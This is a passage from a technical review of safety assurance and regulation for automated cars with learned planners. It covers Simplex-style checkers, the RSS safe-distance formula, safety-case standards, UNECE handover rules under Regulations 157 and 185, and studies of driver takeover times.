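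*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a more serious objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, but this has not been done for level 3 systems. There is no accepted way to calculate, for example, how often a planner may misjudge an unmarked closure if the car must be as safe as a careful driver. With an end-to-end system, it is even less clear which component the target would apply to.

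The document is also strongest on models that learn from examples. Its section on deriving detailed requirements deals with supervised learning, which covers a planner trained by imitation, but a planner trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to examine. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing assurance method for this case. Every stage of development must produce an argument and supporting evidence, and if the model fails a requirement during verification, the developers may have to go back several stages. The running example, a vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones, is much simpler than driving in motorway traffic.

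*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) judges the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for driving systems that include a language model, as some newer ones do. One problem is delay, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each extra second the model takes to answer. ISO may add practical help, since work on a report called *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* began in June 2026, according to DIN.

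### Evidence that doesn't depend on reading the code

The usual reply to the mismatch with ISO 26262 is that a safety argument can rest on something other than code. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* observes that under ISO/PAS 8800, much of that argument moves to the data and the development tools. The argument also relies more on testing, though a finite number of tests always leaves some cases untested.

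Mathematical proof can fill some of those gaps. *Testing Between the Test Cases* applies formal verification to a network that turns camera images into steering commands. The method takes a range of inputs, such as every image between clear air and a given density of fog, and calculates layer by layer the limits within which the steering command must stay. These limits hold for every fog density in the range, including those that nobody tested. However, a steering command can stay within narrow limits and still be wrong, and steering along a lane is far simpler than deciding whether to merge ahead of a van. Guan and colleagues find that formal verification of large end-to-end planners is much less developed than benchmark testing, and describe the public evidence as mostly benchmark scores.

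The remaining option is to put the learned planner under the control of something simpler. ISO 26262 already allows this through ASIL decomposition. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that redundant and diverse subsystems can share a demanding safety requirement, so that each has to meet a lower one. In the most uneven split, a checker must meet the full ASIL D requirement and the planner needs only quality management. This appeals to manufacturers because they can write the checker as ordinary code and trace every requirement. It is allowed only if the checker and planner are sufficiently independent.

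### How a checker works

Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In a car with a learned planner, it could work like this:

1. The planner proposes a path, such as continuing at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane.
2. The monitor receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and checks the proposed path against a few fixed safety rules.
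3. If the path satisfies the rules, it goes to the steering and brakes unchanged.
4. If it violates a rule, the monitor blocks it and the safe controller substitutes a simple action, usually braking in the lane.
5. The monitor repeats the check many times a second and can give control back to the planner when the danger has passed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes separating a learned system's capability from its authority. The system can be as sophisticated as its makers want, but it keeps control only while a monitor allows it. *UniSTPA* (2025), a hazard analysis of end-to-end driving, likewise adds a safety monitor and a safety response to the control loop.

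The Simplex architecture is older than modern deep learning. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and engineers also used it to update controllers while a system was running. It therefore suits planners that change every few months. As long as the monitor and the safe controller stay the same, each new planner is subject to the same limits, so an authority could concentrate on those two components.

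### The safe following distance

A checker needs rules precise enough to calculate. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they point out that a car with flawless functional safety "can still crash into everyone and everything" through bad decisions. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

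The distance rule assumes the worst that the car ahead might reasonably do. That car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes moderately. The minimum safe gap *d* is the distance that leaves them just short of touching when both have stopped:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

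Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The car behind accelerates at no more than *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b* or harder. The car ahead brakes at *B* at most. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead:

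- Distance during the response time at constant speed: 30 × 0.5 = 15 m
- Extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.4 m
- Braking distance of the car behind, from 31.5 m/s: 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 m
- Braking distance of the car ahead: 30² / 16 = 56.3 m

The safe gap is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. At that speed, this is nearly 2.8 seconds, more than the two seconds that many drivers learn to leave. When the gap shrinks to this limit, the car must brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does so will never hit the one ahead, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. A checker can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and use the strictest result, which keeps the calculation fast.

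The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls from 83 metres to 42. Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly raises it to 139 metres, and traffic would hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set the braking values.

IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) defines a minimum set of assumptions that any safety model of this type must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The standard is not tied to RSS and lets developers choose the numbers, with guidance from a companion document, IEEE 3321. It does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

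### What a checker cannot catch

Those perception errors are the main weakness of the design. If the monitor has no record of the parked truck, a path straight into it satisfies every rule. The formula and the proof are still correct, but only for a road without the truck. An end-to-end system makes this worse because it may not produce a list of objects for the monitor to use. If the manufacturer extracts one from inside the model, the planner and the monitor will tend to make the same mistakes.

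The monitor therefore needs its own perception, and even that may not be enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. If two systems each miss a stationary vehicle once in 30,000 encounters and their misses are unrelated, both fail together once in 900 million encounters. But if 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both fail together about once in 3 million encounters, 300 times as often. Shared causes would also undermine the estimate by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who rely on independent sensing subsystems to cut validation driving from about a billion hours to around 100,000.

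*Synergistic Simplex* extends the idea of a checker to perception, where the learned and verified systems cooperate. This is sensible, although a simple verified detector will presumably recognise fewer kinds of object than the learned one. It might confirm that something solid is in the lane but be unable to tell whether it is a police officer or a post.

A checker also enforces only the rules it contains. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones and passed stopped school buses. A distance rule would have allowed both, because a car can roll slowly into an empty closed lane, or pass a school bus while no child is crossing, and still keep a safe distance from everything. Engineers could add a rule about school buses, but each added rule makes the checker more like the sprawling rule-based planner that the learned planner replaced.

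The substituted action can also be dangerous. Braking in the lane is reasonable behind a slowing car, but less so when the monitor has mistaken a bridge shadow for an obstacle and a lorry is close behind. More cautious settings let fewer real dangers through but produce more of these false alarms.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083: how is the whole argument built?

A manufacturer still has to combine the hazard analyses, data records, test results and checker into one safety case. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets out requirements for a well-formed case and lists "prompt elements", topics that developers must consider. UL warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements may not be sufficient. A learned planner falls well within the standard's scope, but the human fallback is mostly outside it. The standard is written for vehicles that nobody supervises.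 It covers whether the vehicle performs its part of a handover properly, but not whether a driver is able to accept control.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), suits a car with a fallback user better because it covers both level 3 and level 4 features. It covers the work from defining the feature and choosing a criterion for acceptable risk through design, verification and validation to monitoring on the road. In its layered safety case, an argument about the whole vehicle rests on arguments about its parts. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. One example solution adapts tactical decisions to what the system can currently do. The motorway car, for instance, might slow down when spray shortens the range of its sensors.

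*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using the two standards together. UL 4600 provides the structure of claims and evidence, while ISO/TS 5083 provides risk criteria and validation metrics.

Few safety cases for learned driving are public so far. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built one for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images, accepts spoken-style instructions and explains its actions in text. They identified hazards in nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and drew the case as a diagram of goals, strategies, context and evidence. One branch of the argument is that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. Another is that it carries out safe ones, which is needed because a car that refused every instruction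 would satisfy the first branch without completing any trips. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context attached to that goal is the CARLA driving simulator, so the work is useful as a template but provides no evidence about real roads.

Part of a safety case for the motorway car could start with the claim that, in daylight, the car will not hit a truck parked in an unmarked lane closure. With the truck's speed set to zero and the other values as before, the RSS formula requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to start braking 121 metres away. The last column of the table lists defeaters, which are specific reasons why an argument might be wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the term in describing an approach named Assurance 2.0.

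| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned planner nearly always merges or stops in time | It trained on varied closures and handles ones kept out of training | Dataset analysis; 30,000 simulated approaches without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence | Real closures may differ from simulated ones |
| If the planner doesn't slow down, the checker stops the car | The checker detects the truck at 150 metres, 29 metres before braking must start | Proof of the distance rule; track measurements of response time and braking | Worn tyres on a wet road may not achieve 4 m/s² |
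| The checker detects the truck even if the planner's perception misses it | The checker uses radar and the planner uses cameras | Separate detection tests; analysis of causes that could affect both | Car radars often struggle to tell a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a sign |

An assessor should spend the most time on the radar, because the argument for the checker depends on it. At this speed, the car covers the 29-metre margin in about one second. If the radar confirms the truck at 110 metres, the car can still stop by braking at about 4.5 m/s². If the radar doesn't confirm the truck until 60 metres, the car would need to brake at 9.4 m/s², which is roughly the most that good tyres can manage on dry asphalt, and on a wet road it would hit the truck.

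## The duties of the person in the driving seat and the rules for handing over control

The person in the driving seat may be another protection against the parked truck, besides the car's planner and checker. How much a safety case can rely on that person depends on their role, which can change during a trip if, for example, the car offers level 3 on the motorway and level 2 everywhere else.

Vehicle regulations specify what the car must do in each case, but national traffic, criminal and insurance law determines who pays or is punished after a crash. UNECE states in Regulation No. 171 that the regulation is not meant to set requirements for drivers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) likewise does not change each country's rules on driver behaviour.

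### Three roles in the same seat

A supervising driver may do only what they could do while driving manually, so they may listen to music but not watch a film. Under Regulation No. 171, the car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the car warns them, and if they still do not react, it stops.

UNECE acknowledges in the same text that the monitoring picks up physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect a wandering mind. It also expects drivers to supervise less as a system improves, because they come to trust it. ETSC's *Briefing* makes the same point and adds that drivers who can take their hands off the wheel tend to react more slowly in emergencies. Newer UN rules for driver assistance rely mainly on the driver staying "visually engaged", according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted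 driving rules*. Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, says that asking people to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second is a recipe for disaster. ETSC campaigns for stricter rules, but UNECE describes much the same mechanism in its own regulation.

The driver of a level 2 car is responsible for a crash whether it happens before, during or after the system disengages, as ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* also notes. A victim may still be able to sue the manufacturer over a defect, but the driver cannot escape blame by pointing out that the car was steering.

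A fallback user may stop watching the road. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry from a European project on automated mobility, gives an example based on SAE J3016. A level 3 car in a traffic jam reaches emergency crews directing all traffic to the exit after a serious crash. The car issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat becomes the driver and steers off the motorway. Until then, the car has to monitor whether this person could take over, but it need not ensure that they watch the road.

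A fallback user still has a duty to respond, so ETSC's briefing oversimplifies when it describes automated driving as designed for the system itself to take full responsibility. Germany's Road Traffic Act provides one example of how to divide responsibility. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay after a takeover request. The driver must also take over without a request if it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended. The car's keeper is normally liable to victims, whoever was driving.

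In Britain, a fallback user will be what the Automated Vehicles Act calls a user-in-charge. BSI, the national standards body, specifies in its vocabulary entry *Fallback user* (2023) that this person must be able to intervene within a time that suits the activities the feature allows. Someone watching a film may need longer than someone looking out of the window, so a manufacturer that permits films has to allow for that. The Highway Code already lets users of self-driving cars look away from the road and watch the built-in screen, provided they can take control when the car prompts them.

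Under the 2024 Act, a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. They keep other duties, such as making sure that the car is insured and that children wear seat belts. The immunity ends when they take control or when the time allowed by the car's request to do so runs out, whichever comes first. It will not apply in practice until the Act takes full effect. Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

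| | Supervising driver (No. 171) | Fallback user (Nos. 157 and 185) | British user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| May do while the system drives | Only what manual driving allows | Stop watching the road, within national law | Stop watching the road and use the built-in screen |
| What the car monitors | Hands, eyes or both | Whether the person is available, then whether they are engaged enough to take over | Whatever the vehicle's approval and authorisation require |
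| Crash before a handover | The driver answers | National law decides; the system was driving | No driving offence by the user; the insurer pays first |
| Crash during a handover | The driver answers | The system is still driving, but the person may be at fault for ignoring the request | The immunity lasts until the user takes control or the time runs out |
| Crash after a handover | The driver answers | The person answers as the driver | The person answers as the driver |

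### Regulation No. 157 from warning to standstill

Regulation No. 157 applies to cars that keep their lane by themselves on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The version that took effect in January 2023 permits speeds of up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. In the text, the person in the driving seat is "the driver" throughout, even while the system is driving.

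The car constantly checks that the person in the driving seat could take over. If they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle their belt, it issues a transition demand, the formal request to take over. It also looks for signs that they are awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or the use of a control meant only for the driver. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not respond after 15 seconds of warning, the car must issue a transition demand.

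A driver who fainted just after satisfying these checks might therefore get no transition demand for 45 seconds. The car may not normally begin its stopping manoeuvre until 10 seconds after the demand. At 100 km/h, it would have covered about 1.5 kilometres by then, but the system would still be driving and would still have to avoid collisions.

When the road is the reason for a takeover demand, the timing depends on whether the system could know about the problem in advance. The United Nations defines a planned event as one known beforehand, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At a steady 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres during the 10-second wait and another 96 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 374 metres before the exit.

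An unplanned event is one that is likely to happen on some trips but isn't known about when a given trip starts. The definition lists road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand to take over as soon as it detects such an event. The unmarked closure is clearly one, and at 300 metres it already leaves less room than the car would need for an exit.

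The transition demand begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. At the same time, the car's own screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving. Within four seconds, the warning must grow stronger and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. The system keeps driving meanwhile and may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it or if a warning jolt at low speed brings the car to a halt.

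If the driver does not respond to a demand to take over, the system performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a standstill. The system must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre. The Regulation sets no maximum wait for unplanned events.

At the closure, the car has to start braking before the stopping manoeuvre officially begins. The system must be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and this duty continues during the transition demand. If the car carried on at 100 km/h for 10 seconds before braking, as people sometimes take this rule to mean, it would be 22 metres from the cones and would need 96 metres to stop.

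The timeline follows a driver who fainted a few seconds before the car detected the closure. It assumes the car starts braking at 2.5 m/s² after four seconds. The limits at 4, 10 and 13 seconds come from the Regulation.

| Time | What happens | Speed | Distance to the cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car detects the closure and issues the demand with a light and a chime; its entertainment screen goes off | 100 km/h | 300 m |
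| 4 s | Latest moment for a stronger warning; the seat vibrates and the car begins to brake | 100 km/h | 189 m |
| 7 s | The warning continues and the driver does not move | 73 km/h | 117 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre; the hazard lights come on | 46 km/h | 67 m |
| 13 s | Earliest moment, in most cases, to begin moving to the hard shoulder; the road crew is using it, so the car stays in its lane | 19 km/h | 40 m |
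| 15 s | The car stops, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on | 0 km/h | 35 m |

The car then stays where it is until someone moves it manually, and nobody can reactivate the system until they have restarted the vehicle.

This works because the car detected the closure from 300 metres away. If it detected the truck only at 150 metres, it would have to begin braking within two seconds to stop at 4 m/s². The driver would still have 10 seconds before the formal stopping manoeuvre, but by then the car would have stopped or hit something. The wait protects people from having to take over abruptly, but it doesn't give the car more room to stop, and a manufacturer cannot count a slow human response as part of the braking plan.

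#### Severe failures

The 10-second minimum has an exception for severe failures, after which the stopping manoeuvre may begin immediately. A severe vehicle failure is one that would also affect manual driving, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe failure of the automated system is a very unlikely fault in an essential component, such as its control unit. A single failed sensor normally counts as severe only if something else makes it dangerous. Otherwise, the car must issue a transition demand at once but still wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre.

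The exception permits an immediate stop but does not require one. The United Nations accepts that a badly damaged system may no longer meet the rest of the Regulation, and such a system need only aim to return control to the driver safely. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures trigger an immediate stop, so the authority can challenge the list before it approves the car. In these cases, braking may exceed the usual limit of 4 m/s².

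#### How the driver takes over

During a transition demand, the driver can take over by holding the steering wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive. Any one of three signs is enough: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning the head towards the driving task. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel triggers a transition demand but does not switch the system off.

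Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to continuous driver assistance. Otherwise, a driver might take over, feel the car still steering and wrongly conclude that the system was still driving. The car is allowed to reduce steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

### A fallback user who is watching a film

Suppose the person is awake but absorbed in a film when the car detects the closure. In a level 2 car, they should not have been watching the film, and they are responsible for any crash. Under Regulation No. 157, they may have done nothing wrong. The car correctly treats them as available because they blink and move their head, even though they don't know about the cones or the van in the next lane.

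The Regulation distinguishes between being available and being attentive, and a driver watching a film is available but not attentive. A film on the car's own display stops when the system issues a demand to take back control, but a film on a phone keeps playing because the rule covers only on-board displays.

The most dangerous moment may come when the person does respond. They look up, see the cones and grab the wheel. Looking ahead satisfies the attentiveness check, so the system can switch off within a second or two, before the person has looked for the van. Waiting could have been better, since the car was going to brake anyway.

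Regulation No. 157 has two safeguards against a panicked swerve. The force and duration needed to override the steering must vary with factors that include the driver's attentiveness. The system may also weaken or suppress an input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. Both safeguards apply while the system is active, but once it has switched off, the driver has only the car's ordinary emergency systems. The Regulation requires only that the car allow "sufficient time", and experiments have to establish how long people need to understand the traffic around them.

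Who answers for a crash depends on a few seconds:

- The car hits the truck three seconds after the demand, before the person has touched anything. The system was driving, and it was supposed to stop for a blocked lane. A British user-in-charge would have immunity. German law would give little reason to blame someone who had barely had time to look up.
- The car hits the truck after nine seconds, and the person has ignored the demand to see the end of a scene. The system should still have braked, so its manufacturer has a good deal to explain. But under German law the person has also failed to take over without delay, and a court could find both at fault. In Britain, the answer would depend on whether the time allowed by the request had run out.
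- The person takes the wheel after two seconds and hits the van one second later. They were now the driver. This is the harshest result, because they were trying to do what the car had asked. A court might consider whether the system should have accepted the takeover, though it is hard to predict how much weight that would carry.

These outcomes give a person a reason not to touch the wheel until they are sure, which may be sensible at the closure but is unwise after a severe failure. They also require good records, because a dispute over one second would depend on what the car's data storage system recorded.

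If a British user-in-charge ignores a takeover request and the car stops in a live lane, they could, in principle, be held responsible for leaving it there, even if there is no collision. Their immunity ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out.

### Availability and engagement under Regulation No. 185

Regulation No. 185 covers far more kinds of road and vehicle than Regulation No. 157, and its handover rules rely mainly on general criteria where No. 157 gives fixed times. Under Regulation No. 185, the system gives up control through a "deactivation procedure", which either the system or the user can start. The requirements are in section 6.2.2 of Regulation No. 185 and section 4.2.2 of GTR No. 26.

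While driving, an ADSF-1 feature must assess whether its fallback user is available. Paragraph 6.2.2.1.4 also covers the information a user needs to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands, Britain and ETSC proposed in May 2026 that the guidance explain this as information the car presents continuously, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. Someone watching a film could then notice a change out of the corner of their eye before any alarm sounded.

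*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. The Regulation's term for a ready user is "suitably engaged", and the adopted criteria include contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area".

An earlier draft of that phrase said "a" relevant area, and the working group changed the article to "the" in May 2026. The accompanying guidance proposal divides the area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one of them may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. If a manufacturer chose only the instrument display, a person who glanced at its flashing warning with one hand on the wheel might count as suitably engaged without having looked outside. An assessor could reject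 such a design under the general safety requirement, but the gaze criterion would provide little basis for doing so.

A manufacturer also has to show that the procedure works for ordinary people. Under draft guidance on paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.4, test users should resemble the people expected to use the system and should not all be engineers. The guidance also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations (GlobalAutoRegs). This partly makes up for the removal of statistical methods from the guidance on paragraph 7.3.2.14.

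If the handover fails, the vehicle should fall back to a mitigated risk condition by itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed guidance in April 2026 clarifying that features must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the operational design domain, whether or not they have a fallback user. Under this guidance, a manufacturer could not justify a worse stopping place by arguing that a person should have taken over.

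The fallback user can also help with things that are hard for the system to interpret. Another guidance proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats handing control to the user as an appropriate response to instructions from a police officer or other road safety agent. The car must still respond to those instructions during the handover. If an officer at the lane closure signals it to stop, it cannot drive on for several seconds while it waits for the user to take over.

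The rules for what happens after the stop are less settled than under Regulation No. 157. A British paper from October 2026 raises open questions about when a feature should deactivate after reaching a mitigated risk condition and what the system must do next. It lists failed handovers among the possible reasons for stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a second British paper points out that the text has no provisions on reactivating the system once a fault has cleared.

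### The amendments proposed in October 2026

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC brought eight change requests about the handover, along with an explanatory paper, to the UN working group's October meeting in Sydney. GlobalAutoRegs summarises each request. Several are described as clarifications, and a careful manufacturer might already do most of what they would require. Without them, though, an authority that objected to a particular handover design would have to argue from general terms such as "unreasonable risk".

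The most important request would amend paragraph 4.1.6.2 of the GTR to require an ADSF-1 feature to fall back to a mitigated risk condition if there is not enough time for a safe transition, or if it could not complete a deactivation procedure it had started. The adopted text does not clearly prevent a system from passing an emergency to an unprepared person. When the car detects the truck at 150 metres, the person watching a film has less than two seconds before braking must begin, so under the amendment the car would have to deal with the truck itself.

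This would probably make cars stop in traffic more often, which has its own dangers on a motorway. But without it, a driver who has just looked up from a screen would have to brake or swerve at once. It also puts the burden on the manufacturer, which can reduce the number of stops by making the system detect problems earlier. "Enough time" is not a specific figure, so manufacturers and authorities would still need to agree on how long a person doing a particular activity needs to take over.

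Under another request, if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time for a handover runs out, the system would have to end the deactivation procedure, fall back to a mitigated risk condition and promptly tell the user why. The adopted text evidently does not make clear what should happen when the procedure fails, so the system could begin to give up control while the user assumes that it is still driving.

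The rule would differ when the user had asked for control. If someone presses the button and then goes back to their phone, the system could cancel the procedure and carry on, since the car was driving normally and would not need to stop.

A related request concerns ADSF-2 features, which need no fallback user. The proposers fear that manufacturers could read the adopted text as requiring the system to begin deactivation whenever a user asks. A level 4 car might then start handing control to a drunk passenger who had pressed the wrong button. The requested amendment would allow deactivation to begin only if the system could assess the user as available to become the driver.

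#### Warnings, screens and the start of the procedure

Regulation No. 185 also lacks the detailed sequence of warnings found in Regulation No. 157. The proposers want a visual signal and a sound or vibration throughout the deactivation procedure. If the user had not begun to re-engage within an expected time, the warnings would have to become stronger or more frequent. They would ease off once the user was responding and enough time remained. If an immediate response was needed, the warning would have to include something the user could feel.

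This is more flexible than the fixed four-second limit, and it avoids sounding a loud warning at someone who is already checking the mirrors. The drawback is that the manufacturer decides what response to expect and when, whereas a tester can check a fixed limit with a stopwatch.

The adopted text of Regulation No. 185 has no rule on in-car entertainment as explicit as the one in Regulation No. 157. The amendment would require the car to suspend any non-driving activity that it provides and allows only because the automated feature is active. A film on the car's screen would stop, while music and navigation could continue. As before, a film on the user's own phone would not be affected.

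The warnings and the suspension both depend on when the procedure starts, but the adopted text does not clearly define that moment for a deactivation started by the system. One request would add that an advance notice, such as a message that the motorway section will end in two minutes, does not count as the start. This seems useful, since the car could prepare people gently without setting off the full sequence of alarms. But the film could keep playing through the notice, so a manufacturer could make the notice long and the real handover short. An authority would have to check that the time after the formal start was sufficient by itself.

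#### Transferring control of the car

The last two requests concern the physical transfer of control. One would require the system to keep safe control until the procedure is complete and to reduce its steering and braking gradually as the user takes over. If this reduction made the vehicle respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. This addresses the lack of an established method for transferring control between the system and the user. In the film-watcher's case, the system would resist or correct a swerve towards the van instead of switching off as soon as the person looked up.

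But shared control can also confuse people. A driver who turns the wheel to avoid debris the system has missed does not want the car to steer against them. If a crash happened halfway through the transfer, it would also be harder to say who was driving, and courts would need a record of both the driver's and the system's inputs.

The other request would tighten the meaning of "suitably engaged". Instead of touching the steering wheel, the user would have to be in a physical position to operate the driving controls and demonstrate an appropriate response to the transfer. Their gaze could move between several relevant areas. Under the present criteria, an inattentive user can count as engaged, since a hand on the wheel proves little about attention. A good driver who is checking the mirrors can also count as disengaged because they are not looking at any single area for long.

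Of these changes, requiring a demonstrated response would probably help most with the film-watcher, because looking up would no longer be enough. It is also the hardest to test. Slowing down for the cones might be appropriate, but so might holding a steady course while checking whether the van leaves a gap. The manufacturer would have to explain how its software distinguishes a person who has deliberately done nothing from one who has frozen.

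None of this is law. The second-phase working group was due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, so the session had produced no result by 6 December. The group's work list includes how features are activated and deactivated, how a fallback user resumes control, and how a vehicle switches from automated driving to driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group decides by consensus and must keep its proposals performance-based and technology-neutral, which may make fixed time limits hard to agree. Authorities will therefore probably have to judge the first handover designs under the text as governments adopted it, without the eight changes.

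## Evidence on how well people take over

To judge whether a handover design gives people enough time, an authority needs to know what people do after the alarm sounds. Someone watching a film on a phone has to put it down, take the wheel, work out where nearby vehicles are, and then brake or merge without hitting them. Most experiments time only how soon people touch the controls, so their results overstate how ready people are.

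### How quickly people touch the controls

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of results, from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments produced 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

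Much of this range depends on how much time the participants had. In the experiment with the longest average, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and people took nearly 20 seconds to take over. In another, participants only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can take over and how fast they think they need to. When people have time to spare, many check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, so they may be slow because they are being careful.

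Some experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of cause and effect:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s | Consistent across methods |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | Consistent across methods |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
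| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Regulation No. 157 stops films only on the car's own screens. The evidence suggests that handheld phones are a bigger problem than those screens, because people have to put the phone down before they can steer. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer alternative.

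The studies' average takeover times also leave out participants who never responded. If 19 of 20 participants take over in three seconds and the last one hits the obstacle without responding, the average is still three seconds, even though 5% of the participants crashed.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Most of these experiments tested emergencies, but many real handovers will be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers in a simulator. Twenty-six drivers travelled at 70 mph on a motorway in normal conditions, either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, and took over when the car prompted them to.

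Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from the car, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more.

The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but might have reacted sooner in an emergency, so that figure does not show how much time people need. But a manufacturer that based the lead time for routine handovers on emergency results would rush many drivers unnecessarily. Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds could make drivers swerve, brake harshly or change lanes suddenly, which endangers others when there was no emergency. Stanton wants designers to accommodate the full range of takeover times instead of the mean or median.

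### How long people need to understand the traffic

A driver's first glance in the mirror roughly indicates when they start to take in the traffic around them. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017) recorded these glances with an eye tracker in a simulator study for German insurers, *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. Their 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, were split into four groups. One drove manually, another monitored an automated car, and the other two read articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h on a motorway. Each participant faced five situations in which the car requested a takeover or, in the manual group, gave a warning at the same point.

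After heavy distraction, 90% of drivers had:

- looked at the road within 3–4 seconds
- put their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals within 6–7 seconds
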